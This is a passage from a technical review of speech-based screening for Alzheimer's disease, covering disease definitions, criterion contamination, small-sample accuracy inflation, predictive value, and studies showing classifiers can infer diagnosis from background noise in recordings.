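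Supporters of the biological definition argue that different brain diseases cause similar symptoms, and that the new drugs target amyloid and probably work best early. Critics object mainly that many people with amyloid never develop dementia, so telling them they have Alzheimer's disease could frighten them without giving them a reliable forecast. Neither group recommends routine testing of people without symptoms, so they disagree less in practice than it might seem.

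The definition of Alzheimer's changes which speech test results count as errors. Under the biological definition, a person with amyloid who speaks and remembers normally has the disease, so a negative result is a missed case, and measuring impairment more accurately would not fix this. Under the clinical-biological definition, the same negative result is correct. The speech test is used to detect impairment, and a blood test or scan is used to establish the cause.

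Under both definitions, if a person has MCI but no amyloid, something other than Alzheimer's disease is causing the impairment. A speech test that flags this person has detected a real impairment, but not one due to Alzheimer's. A study that relies on clinical diagnoses alone can't count these cases, so even a perfect score on its benchmark wouldn't show how specific the test is to Alzheimer's.

### When the label comes from the same kind of test

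Criterion contamination occurs when the standard used to check a test depends partly on that test. For example, a supervisor might rate employees after seeing their scores on the aptitude test that the ratings are meant to check. In speech screening, it happens when the diagnosis is based on the same kind of test that the software scores.

*Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment Using a Machine Learning Classifier* reports a test of software from ki:elements, a speech-analysis company that employed several of the paper's authors, on 404 Swedes aged 75. The software scores recordings of two standard tests. In one, participants learn a list of words and recall it, and in the other they name as many members of a category as they can. The researchers assigned the label of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) by a rule. Participants counted as having MCI if their delayed recall of the word list was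 at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, or if they scored at least one standard deviation below average on both the Stroop test of attention and a fluency test that asks for words beginning with a given letter.

The researchers kept delayed recall out of the speech score to limit the overlap. But the score still used other attempts at the word list, and people who learn few words have few to recall later. One model was trained on 121 people at a Dutch memory clinic, where diagnoses followed a standard psychiatric manual. It detected 62% of the MCI cases there and 79% of those in Sweden. The researchers think the similarity between the tests probably raised performance on the Swedish data.

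The AUCs are less clear evidence of contamination. The Dutch model had an AUC of 0.81 on the Swedish group, but so did the Swedish model on the Dutch group. Age may have raised the AUC on the Dutch group, because the clinic's MCI patients were on average eight years older than its other patients, whereas all the Swedes were 75. Both results could therefore be somewhat too high, for different reasons.

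Contamination can raise a speech score's agreement with the label while making the score a worse measure of memory, as a small calculation shows. Let M be a person's memory and E the chance variation in performance on the day of a memory test, each with a variance of 1. The clinician labels people by the test result, M + E. One speech score comes from a conversation on another day and equals M + F, where F is that day's chance variation, also with a variance of 1. Another comes from a recording of the test itself and equals M + E + G, where G is transcription error with a variance of 0.5. M, E, F and G are independent.

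| Speech score | Correlation with the clinician's test | Correlation with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversation, M + F | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Recording of the test, M + E + G | 0.89 | 0.63 |

A researcher who sees only the correlations with the clinician's test would choose the worse measure. Software that reproduces a clinician's scores can still save labour, but its agreement with those scores isn't independent evidence that they are right.

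A milder version of the problem affects ADNI. Its criteria for MCI have long included recall of a short story, and Storyteller, the test that Skirrow and colleagues studied, also asks people to retell stories. The two tests use different stories and take place on different days, so one bad night's sleep won't affect both. But someone who has always been poor at retelling stories may do badly on both without having declined.

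### Speech compared with amyloid

A brain scan or a sample of spinal fluid can't be contaminated in this way, because the result doesn't depend on anything the person says. The British AMYPRED study recruited 133 people whose amyloid status researchers already knew from such tests. It deliberately included people with amyloid and no impairment, and people with impairment and no amyloid. On their own phones, 115 of them completed at least one full session, in which they listened to stories and retold them. Novoic, the company that funded the study, supplied the software, which used a language model to represent how each retelling differed from the original. The results for short stories, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

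| What the system had to tell apart | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition | 115 | 0.85 ± 0.08 |
| Amyloid from no amyloid, everyone | 115 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| Amyloid from no amyloid, MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease only | 49 | 0.73 ± 0.14 |
| Amyloid from no amyloid, normal cognition only | 66 | 0.71 ± 0.13 |

The system was good at detecting impairment but no better than chance at detecting amyloid in the whole sample. Oddly, it detected amyloid better in each half of the sample than in the whole sample. The researchers suggest that the large differences due to impairment hid the small ones due to amyloid. This could explain some of the drop, but probably not all. If a single score rose with both impairment and amyloid, by amounts that match the AUCs in the table, its AUC for amyloid in the whole sample would be about 0.68, which is at the top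 of the reported interval.

The models for the two halves may have relied on different cues, or the results from such small groups may have been due to luck. Age, sex and education alone also predicted amyloid better than chance among the impaired participants. Among those with normal cognition, the system did well with short stories but not with long ones. The study is therefore good evidence that retelling a story reveals impairment, but weak evidence that it reveals amyloid.

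Skirrow and colleagues extended the work to ADNI4, the programme's current phase, but changed the target, and none of their ADNI4 results concerns amyloid. They trained their models on 101 British and American AMYPRED participants, 46 of whom had MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease. They tested the models on 57 ADNI4 participants with a clinical assessment, 13 of whom had MCI, and on the 426 online volunteers who reported their own diagnoses.

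| Measure | AMYPRED | ADNI4, clinical diagnosis | ADNI4, self-reported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the retelling to the story | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Choice and variety of words | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Pauses and speed | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Sound of the voice | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

These AUCs held up fairly well in a much more ethnically diverse group using many kinds of device. The measures based on words did best in every group, and a measure of how much of a story someone retells is obviously connected with memory. Measures of the sound of the voice, which depend most on the microphone, did worst. But the clinical group included only 13 impaired people, so the AUC of 0.73 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.58 to 0.85. Only 447 of the 914 people who joined the online study finished the speech test. In the British AMYPRED study, people with impairment were more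 likely to drop out, so the ADNI4 results may also leave out some of the people a screening programme most needs to find.

The AMYPRED cut-off did not transfer to the ADNI4 volunteers. In AMYPRED, a cut-off of 66.9 out of 100 on the similarity score flagged 72% of the impaired participants and 25% of the others. The ADNI4 volunteers generally scored lower, perhaps because they had less practice. Among those online, a lower cut-off of 64.7 flagged 52% of the people who reported no diagnosis, so 66.9 would have flagged at least that many.

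A single recording also can't show whether someone has got worse or has always spoken that way. *Longitudinal at-home assessment of connected speech acoustics* describes a design that can distinguish the two. Researchers in Amsterdam followed 50 people with normal cognition, 23 of whom had amyloid. The participants did 17 speech tasks on a tablet over five days, then repeated them after two weeks and after 12, 18 and 24 months. The two-week repeat shows how much a measure varies before the person has had much time to change.

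### Speech collected years before the diagnosis

The two best-known studies that predict a later diagnosis use data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their descendants since 1948.

In *Linguistic markers predict onset of Alzheimer's disease* (2020), Eyigoz and colleagues analysed 703 descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture by 270 participants. They tested their model on one description each from 80 people who all had normal cognition at the time. Half were later diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, on average 7.6 years after the description. The model had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 70%.

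The participants wrote their descriptions, so the study covers language but not voice. This makes it less relevant to a telephone test, but it also rules out some of the worst shortcuts, such as relying on differences in microphones or background noise. Spelling, schooling and writing habits could still have affected the results.

Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease progression within 6 years using speech*, used recordings of cognitive test sessions from 166 people with mild cognitive impairment, 90 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within six years. Their system used a language model to turn transcripts of the sessions into numbers and combined these with age, sex and education. Its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 54% for predicting that everyone would progress. Its sensitivity was 81.1%, which implies a specificity of about 75%.

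This is a real forecast, but it doesn't show that spontaneous speech is enough to make one. The transcripts contain the participants' answers to memory and language tests, and Kwak notes that long neuropsychological tests can predict dementia years ahead without any speech analysis. Researchers would need to compare the language model's predictions with predictions based on the ordinary test scores from the same sessions to find out what the model adds.

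Both studies also predict a yes-or-no outcome. If a person leaves a six-year study after four years without developing dementia, neither outcome can be assigned. *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion* (Hinojosa-Calleja, Calm and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at a memory centre in Barcelona that used survival analysis instead. This method models the time until an event, so it can use the four years during which that person did not develop dementia. It also suits patients, who are likely to ask when they will develop dementia as well as whether they will.

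Press coverage has blurred the difference between forecasting decline and detecting it. Cassella (2026) reported in the ScienceAlert news article *Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline* that the range and precision of a person's vocabulary stand out as a warning sign. The article draws on several sources that support different claims. One is *As words come of age, as words come undone*, a post by the neuroscientist Adolfo García that summarises a review of earlier research. García co-founded a company that sells a speech-testing app.

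The finding about vocabulary comes from a study of more than 1,000 older adults in *npj Digital Medicine*, apparently *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*. The study used speech to estimate performance on cognitive tests, not later decline. According to Cassella, speech was quite informative about people's scores for language and executive function but less so about memory and mental speed. This pattern is a poor match for Alzheimer's disease, in which memory loss is usually the main early symptom. The article's figure of nearly 80% accuracy for forecasts over six years comes from Amini and colleagues, who did not test vocabulary as a separate sign.

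### A clock that also measures hardship

A newer approach trains the model without the diagnosis label. In *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate people's age from recordings of 2,928 Spanish speakers from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, including 1,504 healthy controls and 1,068 people with Alzheimer's disease. The features covered timing, pitch, emotional content, the amount of speech and the kinds of words. A person's score is the estimated age minus the real one, so a 65-year-old estimated to be 72 scores +7. The estimates were off by nine years on average, which is poor for guessing ages, but the team was interested in what the errors correlate with.

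People with Alzheimer's disease sounded older for their age than healthy controls, and people with frontotemporal dementia, which often affects language or behaviour first, sounded older still. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and country, and when they held out each country in turn. Among the Alzheimer's patients, sounding older for one's age went with worse memory (a correlation of magnitude 0.34). The study examined more of the nomological network, the set of relationships that theory predicts for a construct, than most speech studies do, and it found several of the predicted relationships.

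The other correlations are harder to interpret. In the participants with the relevant data, the score correlated 0.21 with p-tau217, a form of tau in the blood that is a good marker of Alzheimer's pathology. It correlated 0.22 with a measure of social disadvantage that combines education, food insecurity, money, access to healthcare and early life. Among healthy controls, the correlation with disadvantage was 0.28, and the researchers found no significant link with p-tau217. So in people without dementia, sounding old was more closely associated with social disadvantage than with this marker of Alzheimer's.

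Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that hardship ages people and that the ageing shows in their speech. Some evidence supports them: deprivation raises the risk of dementia, and in healthy controls the score correlated with estimates of age from brain scans and from chemical marks on DNA. But education had the largest effect on the speech features of all the background factors they examined, and schooling can change how someone describes a picture without changing their brain's health. In a test for Alzheimer's disease, such variation is construct-irrelevant, and it would make poorer people more likely to get a false alarm.

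Both explanations may be partly true. The data come from one point in time, so they can't show whether a disadvantaged person with a high score is declining faster or has always spoken that way. The correlation with tau is also weak (0.21), meaning the two measures share only about 4% of their variance.

### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

Studies with several hundred participants are still unusual in this field, and smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy. Martínez-Nicolás, Llorente and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Years of Research on Automatic Voice and Speech Analysis*, reviewed 35 studies published up to 2020. Several with 20 or 30 patients and the same number of controls had top accuracies of about 97%, while one with 167 patients and 97 controls had 79–82%. The studies used different speaking tasks and probably different kinds of patient, so sample size isn't the only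 possible explanation. But Ng and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as datasets grow.

*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021), by Visar Berisha and colleagues, attributes the problem in clinical speech research to the number of features. Ten features that are each either high or low have 1,024 possible combinations, and 40 speakers can cover at most 40 of them. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of features with many possible values, so most people the model might be used on will have combinations missing from the training data. With so many features, some will also differ by chance between any small group of patients and any small group of controls. One study in the review by Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues began with 920 features. If none were related to the disease, about 46 would still differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level.

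Testing a model on people it wasn't trained on should expose these coincidences, as long as nobody uses the test results to make decisions about the model. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting and selective publication. Both inflate reported accuracy more when the sample is small.

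If a method is truly right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/n) for n test participants, which is 6.8 percentage points for 40 people and 2.7 points for 264. If a team tries ten equally good versions and reports the best, the expected result is about 86% with 40 people and 79% with 264. (This assumes that the versions make independent errors. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller.) If journals then accept only accuracies of at least 80%, even a team that tries a single version has a 30% chance of publication with 40 people, but only about a 3% chance with 264. The journals would contain many small studies above 80% and hardly any large ones, although they all used the same method.

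Choices made during analysis can change the results a lot, even with the same participants. Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues list two analyses by the same research group that both used a verbal fluency task with 187 controls and 38 people with MCI. One reached 92–95% and the other 73%. If these figures are plain accuracies, the second analysis did worse than labeling everyone healthy, which would have scored 83%.

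### What a positive result means when few people are ill

A test's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who have the condition. This value falls as prevalence, the share of all tested people who have the condition, falls. The table shows how far it falls for a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, given to 1,000 people.

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
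|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Benchmarks such as ADReSS, where half of the speakers are patients, correspond to the first row.

In Skirrow and colleagues' study, the similarity score had a lower positive predictive value in groups where fewer people were impaired. With the cut-off set separately in each group to catch about 80% of the impaired participants, the value was 67% in AMYPRED, where 46% of people were impaired; 42% in the ADNI4 clinical group, where 23% were impaired; and 25% among the online volunteers, 14% of whom reported a diagnosis. Specificity was between 62% and 68% in all three groups, so most of the drop comes from prevalence. If 5% of people were impaired, the online group's error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 10%. The pattern was the same for the Dutch model in *Screening for Mild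 Cognitive Impairment Using a Machine Learning Classifier*, whose flags were right 76% of the time in the memory clinic and 30% of the time in the Swedish population sample.

Negative results look much better than positive ones, but largely because most of the online volunteers had no reported diagnosis. Among those who tested negative on the similarity score, 95% had no reported diagnosis, compared with 86% of the whole group.

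Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what happens to the people a test flags. ADNI4 plans to recruit 20,000 people online, take blood from about 4,000 of them and bring about 500 new participants into its clinics. A speech test with many false positives can still save money there, because most of the people it wrongly flags will only have to give a blood sample.

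## Can a model tell the diagnosis from the recording conditions alone?

A model can identify the diagnosis almost perfectly from the recording conditions in the original Pitt recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed all the speech, trained a model on the remaining silence, and got 98.9% accuracy, as reported in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. Results on other datasets are much weaker, and a silence test is easy to over-interpret.

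### How a room becomes a cue

A stretch of a recording where nobody speaks still contains microphone hiss, mains hum and the pattern of missing frequencies left by compression software. None of this depends on the speaker, but all of it can differ between patients and controls, for instance if a team records the patients first and the controls a few years later with new equipment. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, call such differences in medical data "a rather common scenario".

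If a team recorded 90% of its patients and 10% of its controls in a noisy room, a model that labels people by the noise alone will be right about 90% of the time. Splitting the dataset at random into training and test sets can't reveal this, because noise and diagnosis will be linked in about the same way in both sets, even if no speaker appears in both.

Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, deliberately linked background noise to emotion labels by adding a different faint noise to clean recordings of angry, sad, happy and neutral speech. Their model was right 82.5% of the time on new speakers with the same noises, but only 44.2% on the same speech without them. A model trained on clean speech scored 59.3%. The noise therefore inflated the test result and made the model worse at recognising emotions.

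Official test sets can differ from their training sets by accident. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a measure of reverberation differs between patients and controls in the ADReSSo training set but not significantly in the test set. The test set has only 71 people, though, so a real difference would be harder to detect.

### The silence in the Pitt Corpus

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, on the first 35 seconds of each recording, using one recording per person. They trained on four fifths of the people and tested on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in a test set. The model's accuracy on the original Pitt recordings was 97.2%, which looked too good. Accuracy was 80.7% on ADReSS and 77.7% on ADReSSo, which use recordings from the same corpus with noise removed. It was 81.0% on a Mandarin dataset from a Shanghai hospital that used the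 same picture task.

Liu and colleagues next trained a model on participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer the label of the person they were interviewing. The model was 83.1% accurate on Pitt and 64.1% accurate on the Mandarin data. Its training data included no interviewers, so it could hardly have learned how they talk to patients. Background noise is a much more likely explanation. But the paper doesn't say whether the interviewers' clips came only from sessions outside the training set. If some came from training sessions, the model may also have recognised the background of those particular sessions.

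Finally, they used the transcript timestamps to extract the silent stretches of each recording and joined them into one piece. This test gave 98.9% accuracy, or about 3 errors among 260 people. The table shows this result beside those for other parts of the recordings.

| Dataset | Full recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
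| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, after noise reduction | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |

The team reduced noise with software that estimated the steady noise in each frequency band and muted whatever fell below that level. They also evened out the volume. These steps cut accuracy on Pitt silence to 63.1%, about what calling everyone a patient would score, since 168 of the 267 people in the Pitt sample were patients. The result for full Pitt recordings fell by 15 points, to about the level of ADReSS. The Mandarin results barely changed, which suggests that the processing had mostly removed noise rather than signs of the disease.

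The cue was also simple enough for older methods to detect without a neural network. With standard acoustic features, the best classifier was 87.6% accurate on silence from the Pitt corpus. The same methods scored between 49% and 56% on silence from the Mandarin recordings.

The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements. Researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue. For the Pitt Corpus, the finding casts doubt on any result that depends on the sound of the original recordings. Those results can be hard to identify because, as Sun and colleagues point out, DementiaBank distributes both the original corpus and a noise-reduced version, and researchers often don't report which one they used. A later benchmark, ADReSS-M, uses the ADReSSo recordings without the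 noise removal.

### Fainter traces in other Alzheimer's data

The other silence results in the table are less reassuring than they look. The Mandarin test used only 65 recordings, so the 95% confidence interval around 57.3% runs from about 45% to 69%, and the model trained on just 52 recordings at a time. The ADReSS result is compatible with chance. With ADReSSo's 235 recordings, the interval around 61.3% runs from 55% to 68%, above the roughly 51% that calling everyone a patient would give, so some trace of the diagnosis apparently remained after the organisers' cleaning.

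*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result. The researchers used a speech detector to separate speech from non-speech in the ADReSSo training recordings, then trained small neural networks on each. They tested wav2vec 2.0 features and a traditional description of the sound spectrum, repeating every test with 50 random seeds because results on small datasets depend on how the data are divided. On non-speech alone, the average AUC reached 0.66. The team had earlier published a wav2vec 2.0 system for ADReSSo with 78.9% accuracy, and now thinks irrelevant cues probably explain part of its success.

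One cue was in the format of the original MP3 files. Of the 77 controls' files, 16 use a different bit-rate mode from all the others. (The paper is inconsistent about which mode is the unusual one, but only controls have it.) The two modes leave different amounts of noise between 14 and 16 kHz, near the upper limit of human hearing. A model that identified those 16 controls and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC of 16/77 + ½ × 61/77, or 0.60. The bit-rate mode could therefore account for much of the 0.66, but probably not all.

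In a second dataset, from a memory clinic in Chile, the formats differ much more. It has 39 speakers:

| Sampling rate of the file | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11,025 Hz | 16 | 2 |
| 44,100 Hz | 0 | 11 |
| 48,000 Hz | 5 | 5 |

Ranking people only by the share of patients at each of these sampling rates could give an AUC of about 0.90 without any audio. The researchers converted every file to the lowest rate to remove this clue, but still got an average AUC of up to 0.75 from non-speech audio. The sampling rate probably correlates with the type of recorder, whose other characteristics remain after the conversion.

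One ADReSSo result is hard to reconcile with the 98.9%. The organisers gave the team the recordings from before noise removal, and the non-speech results on these were close to chance. ADReSSo's recordings come from the Pitt Corpus, so they should contain some of the noise that Liu and colleagues' model used. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. The ADReSSo team normalised the features by subtracting their average, apparently within each recording. That would remove much of the effect of a constant hiss, which may be what separates the groups. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole speech model, whereas the ADReSSo team trained only a small network on top of fixed features. Nobody appears to have run both methods on the same raw files, so this explanation is untested, but a weak result on silence may reflect the model more than the recordings.

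*A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides software that other researchers can use to run the same kind of check on their own data. The software tries to predict the diagnosis from the non-speech regions and flags the dataset if its predictions are better than chance.

### Depression, Parkinson's disease and slurred speech

Researchers studying dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech, knew of the problem before anyone reported it for Alzheimer's disease. *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) examined two datasets that many dysarthria classifiers rely on. In both, the patients' recordings were noisier on average than the controls'. A simple classifier correctly labelled 81% of the 28 speakers in UA-Speech from the parts of the recordings with speech, and all of them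 from the parts without.

To find out how widespread this is, Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained one kind of classifier on five clinical speech datasets, using the full recordings, only the first second, or only the non-speech parts. The scores below are weighted F1 scores for wav2vec 2.0 features. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each group in proportion to the group's size.

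| Dataset | What the model had to tell apart | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria from normal speech | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression from no depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease from no Parkinson's | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease from no Parkinson's | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
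| UCLASS | Clinic recordings from university ones | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma emphasise how often silence did as well as the full recording, but the datasets differ a good deal and some of the evidence is thin. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result shows that a model can identify where a recording was made, but not that it can use this to infer a diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of participants are not depressed, so a program that called everyone healthy would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66. With one set of features, the scores were 0.67 for silence and 0.66 for the full recordings, which are similar because neither is informative.

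The smallest datasets can't support firm conclusions either. TORGO has 15 speakers and MDVR-KCL has 37, so a test set with a fifth of the speakers contains about three people from TORGO or seven from MDVR-KCL. With one set of features, noise reduction raised the silence score on MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87. There is no obvious reason why removing noise would make silence so much more informative, and with so few people, chance alone could explain the increase. A separate finding by Schu and colleagues, who tested every speaker in turn, makes the TORGO result more credible.

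Neurovoz, by contrast, recorded everyone in the same environment with the same equipment, according to its protocol. Its silence scores are still above 0.5, so either the conditions varied in ways the protocol doesn't mention or the "silence" contained something from the speakers.

### Could the silence contain real signs of illness?

Speech left in the parts labelled silence could explain some of the Neurovoz result. Jouaiti and Ma initially counted a stretch as speech only if the detector scored it at 0.8 or higher out of 1, while the ADReSSo team used 0.5. A stricter threshold leaves more faint speech in the silence, and people with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly. Leftover speech is an unlikely explanation in the Chilean data, because annotators had marked all the speech by hand, including coughs, laughs and sounds such as "um". The results for silence were about the same with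 their markings as with the automatic detector.

Breathing is harder to exclude, since a breath between two phrases usually counts as silence. Pauses could also reveal the diagnosis, because people with Alzheimer's disease pause more. Liu and colleagues didn't give their model the length of each silence, but they joined the silences end to end, and a join can leave an audible jump. More jumps in 35 seconds would mean shorter pauses, so the model could still infer pause length. *Beyond Decodability* avoids this by processing each silence separately.

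Such signals might explain accuracy a few points above chance, but they can't plausibly explain 98.9%. The full Mandarin recordings also contained the speakers' breaths and pauses, as well as their speech, and the same type of model was only 81.0% accurate on them. Breathing also can't easily explain how a model identified the diagnosis from the interviewer's voice.

A model trained on interviewers' speech can learn from what they do. Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, reached 78% accuracy on the ADReSSo training set using only the interviewers' speech, compared with 85% using both speakers. Background noise may have contributed, but an interviewer also has to encourage someone who has stopped after one sentence. The interviewer is then reacting to real difficulty in speaking, but one who knows the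 diagnosis may equally be reacting to that. In that case, the model's accuracy would depend partly on the interviewer's knowledge of the diagnosis.

Researchers have found the same in other interviews. Wang, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models*, cite studies that detected the disease from the examiner's speech alone, a result they attribute to examiner bias. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a paper about the depression interviews of that name, proposes that the interviewer's prompts may inflate the published results. Not every dataset has the problem, since leaving the interviewer out of the Chilean recordings made almost no difference. Even where the interviewer's behaviour reflects impairment, a telephone test with no interviewer cannot use it.

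### An available cue is not always a used one

If a model can predict the diagnosis from silence, something in the silence is correlated with the diagnosis, but another model trained on the whole recording may not rely on it. In the TORGO results, for example, one classifier was 88.9% accurate on non-speech but only 57.8% accurate on complete recordings. It failed to use the cue in the complete recordings, even though more than 60% of their length was non-speech. A different method probably did use the cue, since it scored 71.1% on speech, 100% on non-speech and 91.1% on complete recordings. Both results come from about 15 speakers.

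Published results on the original Pitt recordings vary in the same way. Liu and colleagues list four earlier systems with scores from 82% to 94%. A system that fully exploited the background noise should have scored close to 99%, so at least the weaker systems did not fully exploit it. Some may have used it a little, but this can't be determined from their scores. A system that works only from human-made transcripts has no access to the background noise, but one that uses automatic transcripts could still be affected by it through recognition errors.

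A near-chance result from silence doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues from the recording conditions either. Reverberation is the echo of a sound, so it may be obvious while someone is talking and almost undetectable when nobody is. A silence test would therefore probably miss most of the difference in reverberation in the ADReSSo training set. Ferrer and colleagues similarly warn that even if noise reduction brings the result for silence down to chance, the speech may still carry traces of the recording conditions.

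## Do recording conditions affect a model that also hears the speech, and does cleaning the audio help?

A cue found in the silent parts of a recording matters only if the model still uses it when somebody is talking. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model's predictions change when the recording conditions change but the words stay the same. On ADReSSo, added noise changed up to half of the predictions, though this doesn't prove that the original predictions depended on noise. Cleaning the audio is an unreliable remedy. It largely hides the known shortcut in the Pitt Corpus, but models trained on cleaned recordings often do worse on recordings from elsewhere.

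### Information in a model and information it uses

A pretrained speech model passes a recording through layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. A property of the recording is decodable if a simple formula can recover it from those numbers. But a decodable property influences the diagnosis only if the classifier uses the numbers that encode it.

*Beyond Decodability*, by Serli Kopar and colleagues, examines both questions with three pretrained models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The team left the models unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. HuBERT did best, reaching 87% balanced accuracy at layer 12 in cross-validation on the ADReSSo training set.

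A linear formula could predict the estimated noise level from every layer of HuBERT, and with full recordings it explained up to about 80% of the variation. For reverberation, it explained about 60% in the early layers and much less in the later ones. For MMSE scores, the share explained rose with depth to about 50%. The layers' outputs therefore contained information about both the recording and the speaker's cognition, and the classifier could have used either.

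### Adding noise and echo

To find out what the classifier used, Kopar and colleagues added real and artificial noise or reverberation to each recording at four levels of severity. The artificial noise was a hiss that ranged from 20 decibels quieter than the speech to equally loud. The artificial reverberation took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to fade. The team then tested the participant's speech, the non-speech parts and the full recording separately.

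Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of participants whose predicted label changes when the recording does. If the label changes for 25 of 166 people, the flip rate is 15%. The flip rate counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike, and leaves out score changes that don't cross the cut-off.

The effects of artificial noise and reverberation differed most for full recordings at the first layer, where noise flipped 51% of predictions and reverberation only 8%. This is surprising because noise levels in the original recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, whereas reverberation did in the training set.

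The 51% flip rate is about what would result if noise broke a classifier completely, so that it called everybody healthy. That would flip everyone previously labelled a patient, which is about half the people in a balanced dataset. The first layer is also a poor choice for a diagnostic system, because the middle layers predicted the diagnosis best.

However, the changes were systematic. Kopar and colleagues measured at layer 12 whether each kind of degradation moved the model's numbers towards "patient" or "healthy". In 44 of 48 conditions, the movement was more consistent with one of these directions than 95% of random changes of the same size. Chance alone would produce two or three such conditions. The effects were similar in the other two models and in the 71 test participants.

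### Steering the network from inside

The team also altered the network's internal numbers directly, a technique called steering. For each training participant, they subtracted the numbers for the clean recording from those for the degraded one, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represented "more noise". For a new participant's clean recording, they added a step of typical size in this direction to the numbers at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

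Steering with the loudest noise flipped as many as 42% of predictions on full recordings, mostly from patient to healthy. The effect was greatest at layer 9. The steps there were smaller than at the start of the network, so step size doesn't explain the peak.

As a check, the team subtracted the step instead of adding it. The scores moved in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two sets of changes. If the step were just damaging the network, adding and subtracting it would probably have had similar effects, so this is good evidence against general damage. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents noise, because only three layers separate layer 9 from the classifier's input. If those layers respond roughly in proportion to a change, almost any direction would pass the check.

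Steering can also put a network into a state that no real recording would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues found that several common techniques do this, including steps based on average differences (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Some of these states are harmless, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Researchers disagree about how common one such problem is in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

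On ADReSSo, predictions from speech shifted towards "patient" as the noise added to the audio got louder, but steering moved them mainly towards "healthy". Steering therefore didn't reproduce the effect of actual noise very well, and the results from altered audio are the better guide to what would happen in a clinic.

### Does a flipped prediction reveal a shortcut?

A model can be sensitive to noise without having used noise to make its original predictions. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, draw this distinction for systems that detect fake speech. Under their definition, a shortcut requires the model to have encoded a cue that correlates with the label only because of how the training data was assembled. If new recordings are noisier than the training data, almost any model will do worse, including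 one that learned the right features.

Noise in ADReSSo doesn't appear to meet the first condition, because its measured level hardly differs between the groups. But the measurements are coarse. The average signal-to-noise ratio in the training set is about 77 decibels, which is implausibly high for recordings that began in the 1980s and probably results from the organisers' noise removal. Comparing average noise levels could also miss a difference in the kind of noise, such as that left by the MP3 bit-rate mode that only some of the controls' files use.

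A classifier that uses no shortcut can still have a high flip rate. Suppose it uses only pause length, a real but imperfect sign of impairment. Healthy people average 0 and patients average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a cut-off of 0.5. Added noise then hides the quiet ends of words, which lengthens everyone's measured pauses by 1. The classifier now also flags everyone who previously scored between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 38% of healthy people and 24% of patients. With groups of equal size, the flip rate is 31%.

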